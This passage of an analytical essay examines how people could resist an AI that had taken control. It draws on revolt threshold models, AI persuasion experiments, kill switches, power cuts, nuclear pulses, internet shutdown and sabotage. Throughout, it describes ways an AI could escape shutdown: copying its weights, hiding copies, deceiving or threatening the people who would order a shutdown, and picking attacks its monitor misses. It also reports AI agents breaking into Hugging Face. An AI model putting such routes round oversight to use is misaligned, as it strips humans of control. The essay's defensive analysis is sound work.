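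The most relevant episode is the rebellion that followed Pizarro's victory. The Spaniards had installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor, but he escaped and started a revolt. By then the Incas knew who they were fighting. They wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, the capital, and Manco withdrew as his followers lost heart. The Spaniards did not complete their control of the region until 1572, four decades after Pizarro's arrival.

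## Organising a revolt under a ruler that watches and persuades

Manco Inca could raise an army because his people knew who ruled them, could plan out of the Spaniards' hearing, and could expect their neighbours to turn up. Any collective revolt needs the same conditions. People need some reason to think that others will act too, since a person who attacks a guard post alone usually dies.

Human dictators put much of their effort into the last two. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021) that governments fall when a large enough share of the local military power coordinates a rebellion. A totalitarian government can therefore try to stop people from discussing rebellion. It can run the schools and the news, plant spies, and pack people so densely that somebody overhears everything they say. It can watch the officials who run this system even more closely.

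### How one person can stop a revolt

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why the second need, confidence in others, is so fragile. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose each of 100 people will join a revolt once a certain number of others have acted, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still throw the stone, but nobody would join because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act. An observer would probably conclude that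 the first crowd was furious and the second fairly content, even though the average threshold rose only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everyone joins only if, at every level of participation L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. The altered crowd fails at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. A crowd in which everybody has a threshold of 1 would never start, although its members are far more willing to act than most people in the crowd that rose.

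A ruler can therefore stop a revolt without frightening or winning over the whole population. In Granovetter's crowd, it only has to deter the person with threshold 1, which leaves the stone-thrower alone. Deterring the person with threshold 40 instead would leave 40 people in the street. The most willing rebels matter most, and they are probably also the easiest to find, because they are the most likely to have complained aloud.

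Real people are less rigid than this, and Macy and Evtushenko tested what happens if they sometimes act too early or too late. In their simulations, a person with threshold T acts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where L is the percentage of the group already acting and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, somebody who is still waiting for another 10 percent of the group has about a 12 percent chance of acting anyway at each step.

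In groups of 100, with thresholds following a bell curve around 25, only about a quarter of the revolts spread to nearly everyone when thresholds were strict. With that small amount of randomness, practically all of them did within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed about ten steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. The result depends on the bell curve. When thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99, as in Granovetter's crowd, participation settled at around half. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such accidental starts may help explain surprises like the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

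In the simulations behind this hopeful result, people who act too early suffer no penalty, and everyone knows how many others are acting. An AI ruler could change both conditions. With enough cameras, it could arrest anyone who acted early within minutes. If it also ran the phones and the news, it could hide the act from everyone else, or tell each person that nobody else had joined.

### Keeping the secret

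If people can't rely on a spontaneous crowd, they have to organise beforehand, and each recruit adds to the risk of discovery. If a plot has 50 members, each with an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance that all stay hidden is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. Each member's risk would have to fall to about 1.4 percent for the plot to have an even chance of staying hidden. A plot of ten people would have about a 60 percent chance of staying hidden at the original 5 percent risk, but ten people can seldom bring down a government.

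Underground movements have often dealt with this by dividing into cells whose members know only each other. If the 50 conspirators form ten cells of five, each cell has a 77 percent chance of staying hidden, so on average seven or eight cells survive. The chance that nobody is caught is still 8 percent, but an arrest now exposes only one cell.

Cells make the threshold problem worse, though. A cell that knows nothing about the others can't tell how many there are or whether they will move on the agreed day, so its members may well decide to wait. To coordinate, the cells need someone to carry messages between them. One-time pads would stop the ruler from reading the messages, but it could still notice who met whom.

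The 5 percent is an invented figure, and the true risk could be much higher under a ruler with hundreds of millions of watchers. At 20 percent per person, even a cell of five would have only about a one-in-three chance of staying undiscovered. The risks also wouldn't be independent, because a ruler that discovered how one cell passed its messages would look for the same method everywhere.

### Knowing who the enemy is

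Unlike most rebels, people rebelling against an AI might not know whom they are fighting, and even a working government could struggle to find out. RAND explored this problem in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues described in *Infinite Potential* (October 2025).

RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group had only officials.

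In the first of two turns, the committee learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

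What participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before it spread further.

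The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely. Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

By the second turn, the participants knew who the enemy was but had no reliable way to counterattack. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines on a large scale. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the telephone and data network, which the committee needed to coordinate with companies and allies. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health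 care, a prepared channel to Beijing, and some understanding of the AI's psychology so they could try to talk to it. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

Participants in two of the runs also discussed what ordinary people should do, but neither group reached agreement. Some favoured something like civil defence, perhaps with civilians destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

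The exercise is set during an attack, while government still works. The president can give orders that the army obeys, and can reach Beijing by phone. After a takeover, there might be no such committee, and conspirators would have to do without staff, intelligence reports or a lawful chain of command. The story also followed a script, so Smith and colleagues learned what experienced people would want to do, but not whether any of it would work.

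A real attack in July 2026 took about as long to attribute as the fictional one. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it published in August. The answer came from the company running the agents, and people under an AI ruler couldn't count on that sort of help.

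If an AI announces that it rules, as Colossus does, its subjects at least know who is in charge. But an AI could also govern through human officials, much as Cortés governed through a captive emperor. Some of its subjects might then blame the president, others a foreign power, and others a company, so they might not revolt together even if they were all ready to revolt.

### Talking people out of it

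Colossus predicted that people would come to defend its rule. A persuasive enough ruler could help bring this about by talking potential rebels out of acting or talking their neighbours into reporting them. There is now fairly strong evidence that AI systems persuade strangers better than skilled people do, at least in writing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a comparison group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

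The human persuaders were random members of the public, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

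| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

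Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

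If the chatbots persuaded people mainly through the volume of information they supplied, a superintelligence's extra ability might help it less than expected, because people can read only so fast. But these commercial chatbots followed a simple strategy, and a more capable system might find a better one.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. A ruler could repeat the conversation every week, but nobody yet knows whether repetition would sustain the effect or make people lose interest.

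Deciding whether to join a revolt is also very different from forming an opinion on a policy or deciding what to do with a pound. The participants had volunteered for these conversations and had little to lose by changing their minds. Someone whose brother the ruler has killed may not be open to persuasion. The human persuaders were also strangers, whereas conspirators usually recruit friends and relatives, over whom they may have influence that no stranger can match. However, the threshold model suggests that a ruler may need to change only a few minds, and it could concentrate on the people most likely to start a revolt.

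Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer the counter-hypothesis that persuasion is never assured and risks detection. The experiments are compatible with the first claim, since even the AI failed to convince about half of its opponents. The risk of detection is a good reason for caution in an AI that is still hiding its plans, because one guardian who refuses can warn the others. After an open takeover, the ruler has no plan left to hide, so it can try to persuade a thousand people, fail with 900 of them, and be no worse off.

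### What an AI ruler would not share with human dictators

Even rulers who crush every revolt have eventually fallen. War, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008; quoted on Econlib in 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or have merely been unlucky. Hitler's Reich lost a war after less than 13 years, and after Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

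Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime's long-term survival depends mainly on succession. The next generation of leaders can see how people live in freer countries, and may lose faith in their own system. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours. On Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that such a government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1 percent. Caplan admitted he was guessing, and 80,000 Hours called its own calculation highly simplified, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't mean much.

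Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI with roughly human abilities would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, if the institution began with uncontested military and economic dominance.

An AI doesn't age, and copies stored in many places would survive any local disaster or assassination, so an AI ruler wouldn't face the usual succession problem. This may matter less than Caplan thought, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than ageing.

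One of those reasons is disloyalty. A dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, and many revolts succeed because the army joins them or stands aside. If AI systems that share the ruler's goals do these jobs, rebels have no officers to win over and must defeat a force that stays loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that human leaders could gain the same advantage from an AI workforce loyal only to them. This would severely weaken any resistance, because on Hanson's account governments fall when enough of the local military power turns against them, and perhaps no part of a loyal AI force could.

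The loyalty of AI subordinates is also the least certain part of the lock-in argument. Systems that keep learning might slowly change their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise the others, and taking majority votes. If each of five copies had an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong about once in 100,000 times. But unlike human officers, who tend to defect for their own reasons, identical copies are likely to share their faults, and an argument or a piece of data that misleads one could mislead all of them.

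Their argument assumes that somebody has already learned how to give an AI the intended goals, and they explicitly do not consider what would happen after misaligned AI took over. A misaligned ruler exists because its makers failed at that task. It would face the same task whenever it wanted to build a more capable successor. It could avoid the risk of failing by not improving itself, and it would lose little by this if it had no rivals.

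Imperfect surveillance is the other great limit on human dictators. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan finds the secret police in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* implausibly efficient because they arrest almost nobody who is loyal, whereas real totalitarian regimes heavily persecuted their loyal followers.

An AI ruler could watch everyone, but it would still have to work out who was plotting. In a country of 10 million people with 1,000 plotters, a system that correctly identifies 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly accuses 1 percent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A human police force would struggle to investigate them all. An AI with watchers to spare could follow every one of them for months and clear most, so false accusations would probably be a much smaller problem for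 it.

A revolt might still surprise a superintelligent ruler, because people under a dictatorship learn to hide what they think. Macy and Evtushenko note that scholars have used this concealment to explain why the revolution in Iran and the Soviet collapse surprised almost everyone. Even a very intelligent observer has little evidence about someone who has never said or done anything disloyal, and that person may not know what they would do if a crowd formed outside.

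The ruler could respond by arresting everyone it was unsure about, but the threat of arrest deters people only if they can avoid it by obeying. If the ruler arrests the innocent as often as the guilty, people have less to lose by joining a revolt, and their thresholds for joining fall.

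## Destroying or disconnecting the machines

An AI ruler is a program running on computers that need electricity, so anyone who could turn those computers off would not need a revolt. "Just unplug it" is probably the most common reply to warnings about AI takeover. It would have worked on Colossus, a fictional computer housed inside a single mountain, if its designers had kept a way to cut its power.

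Today's AI systems are harder to unplug. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and that an AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could use. Copying is easy because a trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, which any sufficiently powerful server can run. The largest openly published models take up roughly a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

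Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) write in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that running a model takes much less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," says Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

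Suppose an AI has hidden 20 copies of itself, and searchers have a 90 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. A hidden copy can't do anything until it runs on a server, though, so people could instead try to leave the AI with too few computers. That is easier, because the most powerful chips are scarce and mostly sit in large buildings. But if the AI in control were running 300 million copies, Karnofsky's figure, and people destroyed nine-tenths of its chips, it could still run 30 million.

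### The switches that exist

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible equivalents for AI at every level from a single chip to the network. A switch may belong to someone other than the company that made the AI. A narrow switch, such as one that blocks a single internet address, does little other damage but requires somebody to know exactly where the problem is. A blunt one might disconnect a whole data centre, including every other customer in it. Stopping an AI that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several blunt switches, whose owners would have to coordinate.

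AI companies have concentrated on noticing trouble early. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

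Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, but its published results are worse. Its monitor was tested ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. A misaligned AI that knew the monitor well would presumably choose attacks that it always missed. The research group METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

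These systems work only on equipment that the operator still controls, and stopping an agent doesn't undo actions it has already started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment that may still go through because the agent sent the instruction to another system before it was stopped. It also describes August guidance in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that operators may need to cut an agent's network access and its link to the servers running its model.

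The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Congress has not passed, would make such switches compulsory. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down an AI that had caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or had sabotaged a lawful shutdown. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, but no such company would be running a stolen copy on hijacked servers. A company ordered to shut down an AI would also have to preserve the model's weights, which investigators would want, but anyone who holds the weights can start the AI again.

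A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, which Axios also describes, would prevent AI chips from running without a valid licence. If the licences expired every month, an AI would stop unless people renewed them, whereas every other off switch requires somebody to act. People could shut down even an AI that had already taken control by refusing to renew, as long as they still held the signing keys somewhere it couldn't reach. But the AI could threaten the keyholders, and it would no longer need licences once it could make its own chips. The scheme would also have to be in place before the AI took control. Versions of the technology exist, but the Center says they need hardening against sophisticated attackers, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into all of those chips.

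### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues place electricity at the end of a ladder of responses, because cutting it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for trouble | Developer or operator | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
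| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of contact or compromised |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and hosting companies | They miss one connection |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

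Colgan and colleagues explain that a capable AI could make several of the six steps fail at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false readings so that they see nothing wrong. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the steps fail independently, which would put the chance of all six failing below 2 percent if each had a 50 percent chance of failing.

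The last step is less effective than it sounds, because large data centres have generators and batteries that take over when the grid fails. When a power line outside Washington went down, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds, according to the design company ZURB. 404 Media reported that the sudden loss of demand made lights flicker in homes from Washington to Chicago.

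Many new data centres may hardly need the grid. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 in the United States whose developers plan to build their own power plants, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, or about 30 percent of all planned capacity. Developers don't finish everything they announce, but Cleanview traced equipment deals for about two-thirds of these projects. Most of the generating equipment it could identify burns natural gas, so somebody could still cut off the gas, but that would take longer than disconnecting a data centre from the grid and would require persuading or compelling another company.

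Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut an escaped AI's power fast enough today. They think a power cut would be most useful in a mid-level emergency, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identified hardware. It is unlikely to work if the AI can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre. OpenAI gives its staff more than twice that long to decide whether an alarm is false.

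### A pulse from space

In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks AI agents, compared a universal off switch to shutting down the internet globally, meaning that neither was practical. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examined whether a global internet shutdown or two other extreme measures could stop an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

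He considered only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. That ruled out local power cuts, as well as missile strikes on data centres, which he thought would be difficult to scale up. He assumed that the AI could survive without human maintainers. He also assumed that the American government still commanded its own forces, so his scenario is a takeover still in progress.

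The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude. The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons off air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and their motion sends a powerful electromagnetic pulse towards the ground. The first part of the pulse, called E1, lasts about a millionth of a second and does the most harm to electronics. The second part has an effect similar to lightning. The third, E3, is much slower and drives currents through long power lines, which could wreck parts of the grid.

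At its strongest, E1 produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. A wire one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which could permanently damage the small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more. A bigger bomb adds little, because beyond a certain yield the field stops growing.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Every 20 decibels of shielding divides the field by ten. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels, which would reduce those 500 volts to 50. Concrete and masonry provide less, though still a significant amount, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that data centres, the most likely targets, would be among the better-shielded buildings. A superintelligence with time to prepare could add much more shielding, since American military standards for hardened facilities call for about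 80 decibels, which divides the field by 10,000.

In 1962 the electromagnetic pulse from an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, knocked out streetlights in Hawaii some 1,400 kilometres away. That damage is a poor guide to how a pulse would affect a modern server hall, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off another one.

Coverage is the next difficulty. To produce the strongest field on the ground, a warhead must generally explode below 100 kilometres. From that height the pulse can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75 percent of its peak over only about 100,000, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. A tenth of the world's land is about 15 million square kilometres, which would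 take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The United States has many more warheads than that, though it would also need suitable designs and enough missiles to put them in the right places. It couldn't fire them all at once, because each explosion ionises the air, which has to recover before the next pulse can work. Nobody knows how long that takes, and the AI could use the pauses to react.

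Other nuclear powers would see American missiles launching and their own electronics failing. Unless the United States had convinced them of its intentions in advance, this would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Vermeer adds that the pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it would recover, but people would have lost the power and communications they needed to fight it. He concludes that the pulse may not be viable. He also notes that if a government knew which data centres the AI was using, it would do better to cut their power. Governments would therefore have the most reason to consider a pulse when they didn't know where the AI was, but they would also need the most warheads in that case.

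### Turning off the internet

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. The internet consists of separate networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's figure, that pass traffic to one another. No central office runs it, and its designers built it to keep working when parts fail. Vermeer considers three ways of attacking it, which a government could combine.

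One way to disconnect the machines is to remove the routes between networks. Every network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on, using a shared set of rules called the border gateway protocol. A small group of very large companies owns the backbone that connects everyone else. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

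The government would need control of nearly all of those companies at once, and most of them are probably based outside the United States. There is no published list of them. Automatic monitoring would detect a disruption that large and might reverse it. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks and private connections.

Another target is the domain name system, the directory that translates a name such as example.org into a numerical address. Thirteen root servers are at the top of the directory, and 12 organisations operate them through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the easier plan to carry out.

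It might also do the AI little harm. Many computers keep copies of the directory's answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, only the names would stop working. People need names because long numbers are hard to remember, but an AI could store the numbers and never look anything up.

The most thorough method is to disconnect the machines physically. Networks plug into each other's equipment in buildings called exchange points. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active ones, while the database PeeringDB lists more than 1,000 with at least two networks. Submarine cables reportedly carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents, and there are more than 600 of them, including those still being planned.

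Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But private links and satellites would remain, and Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available. A serious attempt would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government.

How much a partial shutdown helps depends on what the AI needs the network for. Copying a one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours over a satellite connection of 100 megabits per second, compared with 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A written order of a few hundred words would still arrive almost instantly. Slower connections could considerably slow an AI's spread while hardly affecting its ability to direct its existing copies.

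None of the three methods removes the AI. Each copy stays on its computer and can keep running there. People would have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Hospitals, payments, traffic control and much of the power system would be disrupted at the same time.

### Programs that hunt programs

Vermeer's third option is to use AI against AI, by which he means tools with a narrow purpose and limited freedom to act. An autonomous AI with its own goals would instead be an ally that humans had to bargain with.

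The simpler tool would compete with the rogue AI for computing power. Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist calls such programs "digital vermin". They would spread from machine to machine, altering themselves to suit each one, and fill their processors with useless calculations, leaving less capacity for the rogue AI. They would work much like the programs criminals already use to secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

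The vermin would have to be good at breaking into computers and adapt faster than the rogue AI could exterminate them. Ideally they would also have an off switch so that people could get their computers back afterwards, but the AI might find it and use it.

The other tool, which Vermeer calls a hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue system and delete it. A worm called Welchia, released in 2003, is a modest precedent. It broke into computers through the same flaw as a destructive worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. It was also programmed to delete itself on a set date. Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its search for new machines to infect clogged networks so badly that some administrators considered it the worse of the two. Blaster was also a simple program with no defense against being deleted.

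A hunter AI strong enough to beat an adaptable AI might need as much independence as its opponent. People would then have released a second powerful AI that they might be unable to control. If they restricted it, or had another AI supervise it, the restrictions could make it lose. Vermeer thinks it possible that no hunter could be both strong enough to win and safe enough to release.

He does think the hunter might overcome this with more computing power. A rogue AI has to steal its computing power, machine by machine, from owners who try to stop it, while the hunter's makers could give it whole data centres. If an AI's ability depends largely on how much computing power it has, a restricted hunter might beat an unrestricted opponent that has far less. No experiment has tested either side of this argument. Anthropic's monitoring results are a reason for caution, because detecting misbehaviour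 is still unreliable even on a company's own system, and the hunter would have to work on machines where the rogue AI was already running.

Vermeer suggests using the three options in layers. The hunters would be used first, an internet shutdown would then keep any surviving copies from spreading or coordinating, and the nuclear pulse would be the last resort. The layers could interfere with each other, because the hunters also need the network to reach their targets, and a pulse could destroy the data centres they run on.

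He draws three conclusions:

- Existing technical tools may offer no effective answer to an AI that has spread worldwide. Counter-AI looks relatively more promising than the others but is highly speculative.
- Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. If they had, many countries could take rapid local action together, and the United States wouldn't have to try something drastic alone.
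- The likely lack of good tools makes prevention all the more important.

He calls his analysis preliminary, and it includes no tests. But he assumes favorable conditions for humans, including a working government, loyal armed forces and a willingness to accept enormous damage. If the options look poor under those conditions, they should look worse without them.

### When the AI holds the switches

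All of these plans begin with an order that other people carry out. The president orders a launch, a ministry instructs the network companies, or a manager tells an engineer to shut down a building. After a takeover, the AI gives those orders or controls the people who do. Resisters would have to identify the machines running the AI and then seize the means of destroying or disconnecting them.

**Warheads.** A ruler like Colossus controls the missiles, and people would need dozens of them, with valid launch codes, to create an electromagnetic pulse over any large area. A rebellious crew with a single warhead could hit at most one region hard. Other governments might be unable to retaliate, but the ruler could, and it could target cities. It would also have had years to shield its servers, store backups and install generators. People would have far less shielding, so the ruler could use a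 pulse to destroy their radios and vehicles.

Even if the pulse worked perfectly, it would hurt people more than the AI. A stored copy of an AI needs no electricity and could be started a decade later, while a city without power soon runs short of clean water, then food and medicine. A self-sufficient ruler could have a few shielded robots restore one data centre and continue from there, but a dependent ruler would need people to do the repairs. That would give the survivors real leverage, if enough of them were left and could agree to refuse.

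**Networks.** An internet shutdown looks somewhat more useful after a takeover than before one. The ruler would need the network to watch people through millions of cameras and persuade them through millions of screens. People who already plot using couriers and paper would lose much less in a shutdown. If a shutdown kept the ruler from seeing what was happening in one city for a day, a crowd could form there before the ruler could arrest the first few people to gather or hide the news of them.

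Network technicians would have to cut the connections while the ruler watched them, and they could probably do it only locally. The ruler's separated copies would also keep working towards the same goals, and each could guess fairly well what the others would do. They might therefore avoid the confusion that often follows when a human army loses contact with its headquarters. The ruler could also kill people until somebody restored the connection, as Colossus did when its cable to Guardian was cut.

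**Counter-AI.** The hunter loses its main advantage after a takeover, because the ruler now owns the data centres and the hunter has to steal computing power from a vigilant owner. Its makers would also need to build and test a very capable program without the ruler noticing. A hunter built before the takeover and kept offline might work better, although the ruler would have been changing its own systems ever since.

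The AI would control the kill switches too. Opponents of the American bill have argued that a compulsory switch would cause the catastrophe, as in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). An AI that captured the switches could use them to shut down every other AI that people might turn to for help. Licensed chips carry the same risk, because an AI that got hold of the signing keys could decide which computers in the world were allowed to run.

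### Sabotage

People who can't obtain warheads or command a network might still damage the ruler's equipment where they live or work. Data centres are large and immovable, and they need a constant supply of power and cooling. The ruler can't hide the biggest ones, and a dependent ruler has to let human workers inside. Those workers would face the same surveillance as Forbin's missile crews, and probably the same punishment.

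A single successful attack would achieve little against a superintelligence with copies elsewhere. Repeated attacks would weaken it only if they destroyed computers faster than it could replace them. As an invented example, suppose saboteurs destroyed 5 percent of its computing every month and it rebuilt 2 percent. After two years it would have about 48 percent left (0.97^24). If it rebuilt 5 percent a month, two years of dangerous sabotage would leave its computing roughly unchanged. And 5 percent a month would be a lot for a secret movement to destroy.

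The comparison also leaves out what the ruler needs its computers for. Holding power may take far less computing than winning it did, so a ruler that has lost half its machines could stop its research and keep its surveillance cameras running. It could also move its most important copies somewhere saboteurs can't reach, such as a guarded underground site with its own reactor, and use the exposed data centres for less important work.

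Some damage would be harder to recover from. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories that rely on specialised machines and thousands of skilled people, and large grid transformers can take years to replace. A superintelligence without robots able to do this work could wait years to replace destroyed equipment. Power cuts would also hurt the population, and hospitals and water pumps would usually run out of backup power before a well-supplied data centre did. People might therefore report neighbours who sabotaged their city's power supply.

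## Refusing to work: how long the ruler needs people

People who keep an AI's machines running can hurt it by refusing to work. Colossus's maintenance crews never tried this, although the machine could not aim its missiles without them. A strike needs no explosives and leaves the power stations intact for whoever takes over next. But it works only if the ruler still needs the workers and many of them refuse together, which is hard to arrange under surveillance.

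### Why rulers need obedience

The American political theorist Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on rulers' need for other people's cooperation in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). No dictator can personally collect the taxes, drive the trains and guard the prisons. Sharp traced a ruler's power to six sources: the belief that people ought to obey, the number of people who obey, their skills, the habits that make obedience feel normal, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including the ability to punish, because the police who beat strikers are themselves obeying orders.

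People can therefore weaken a ruler by withholding their labour and skills in a general strike, as Nepstad (2012) explains. They can also undermine the ruler's ability to punish, either by encouraging soldiers to mutiny or by continuing to resist despite punishment. If a movement withdraws enough support, the regime can no longer operate.

The same theory implies that some people have no such power. A government that wants a minority's land but has no use for its labour loses nothing when that minority goes on strike.

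### The record against human governments

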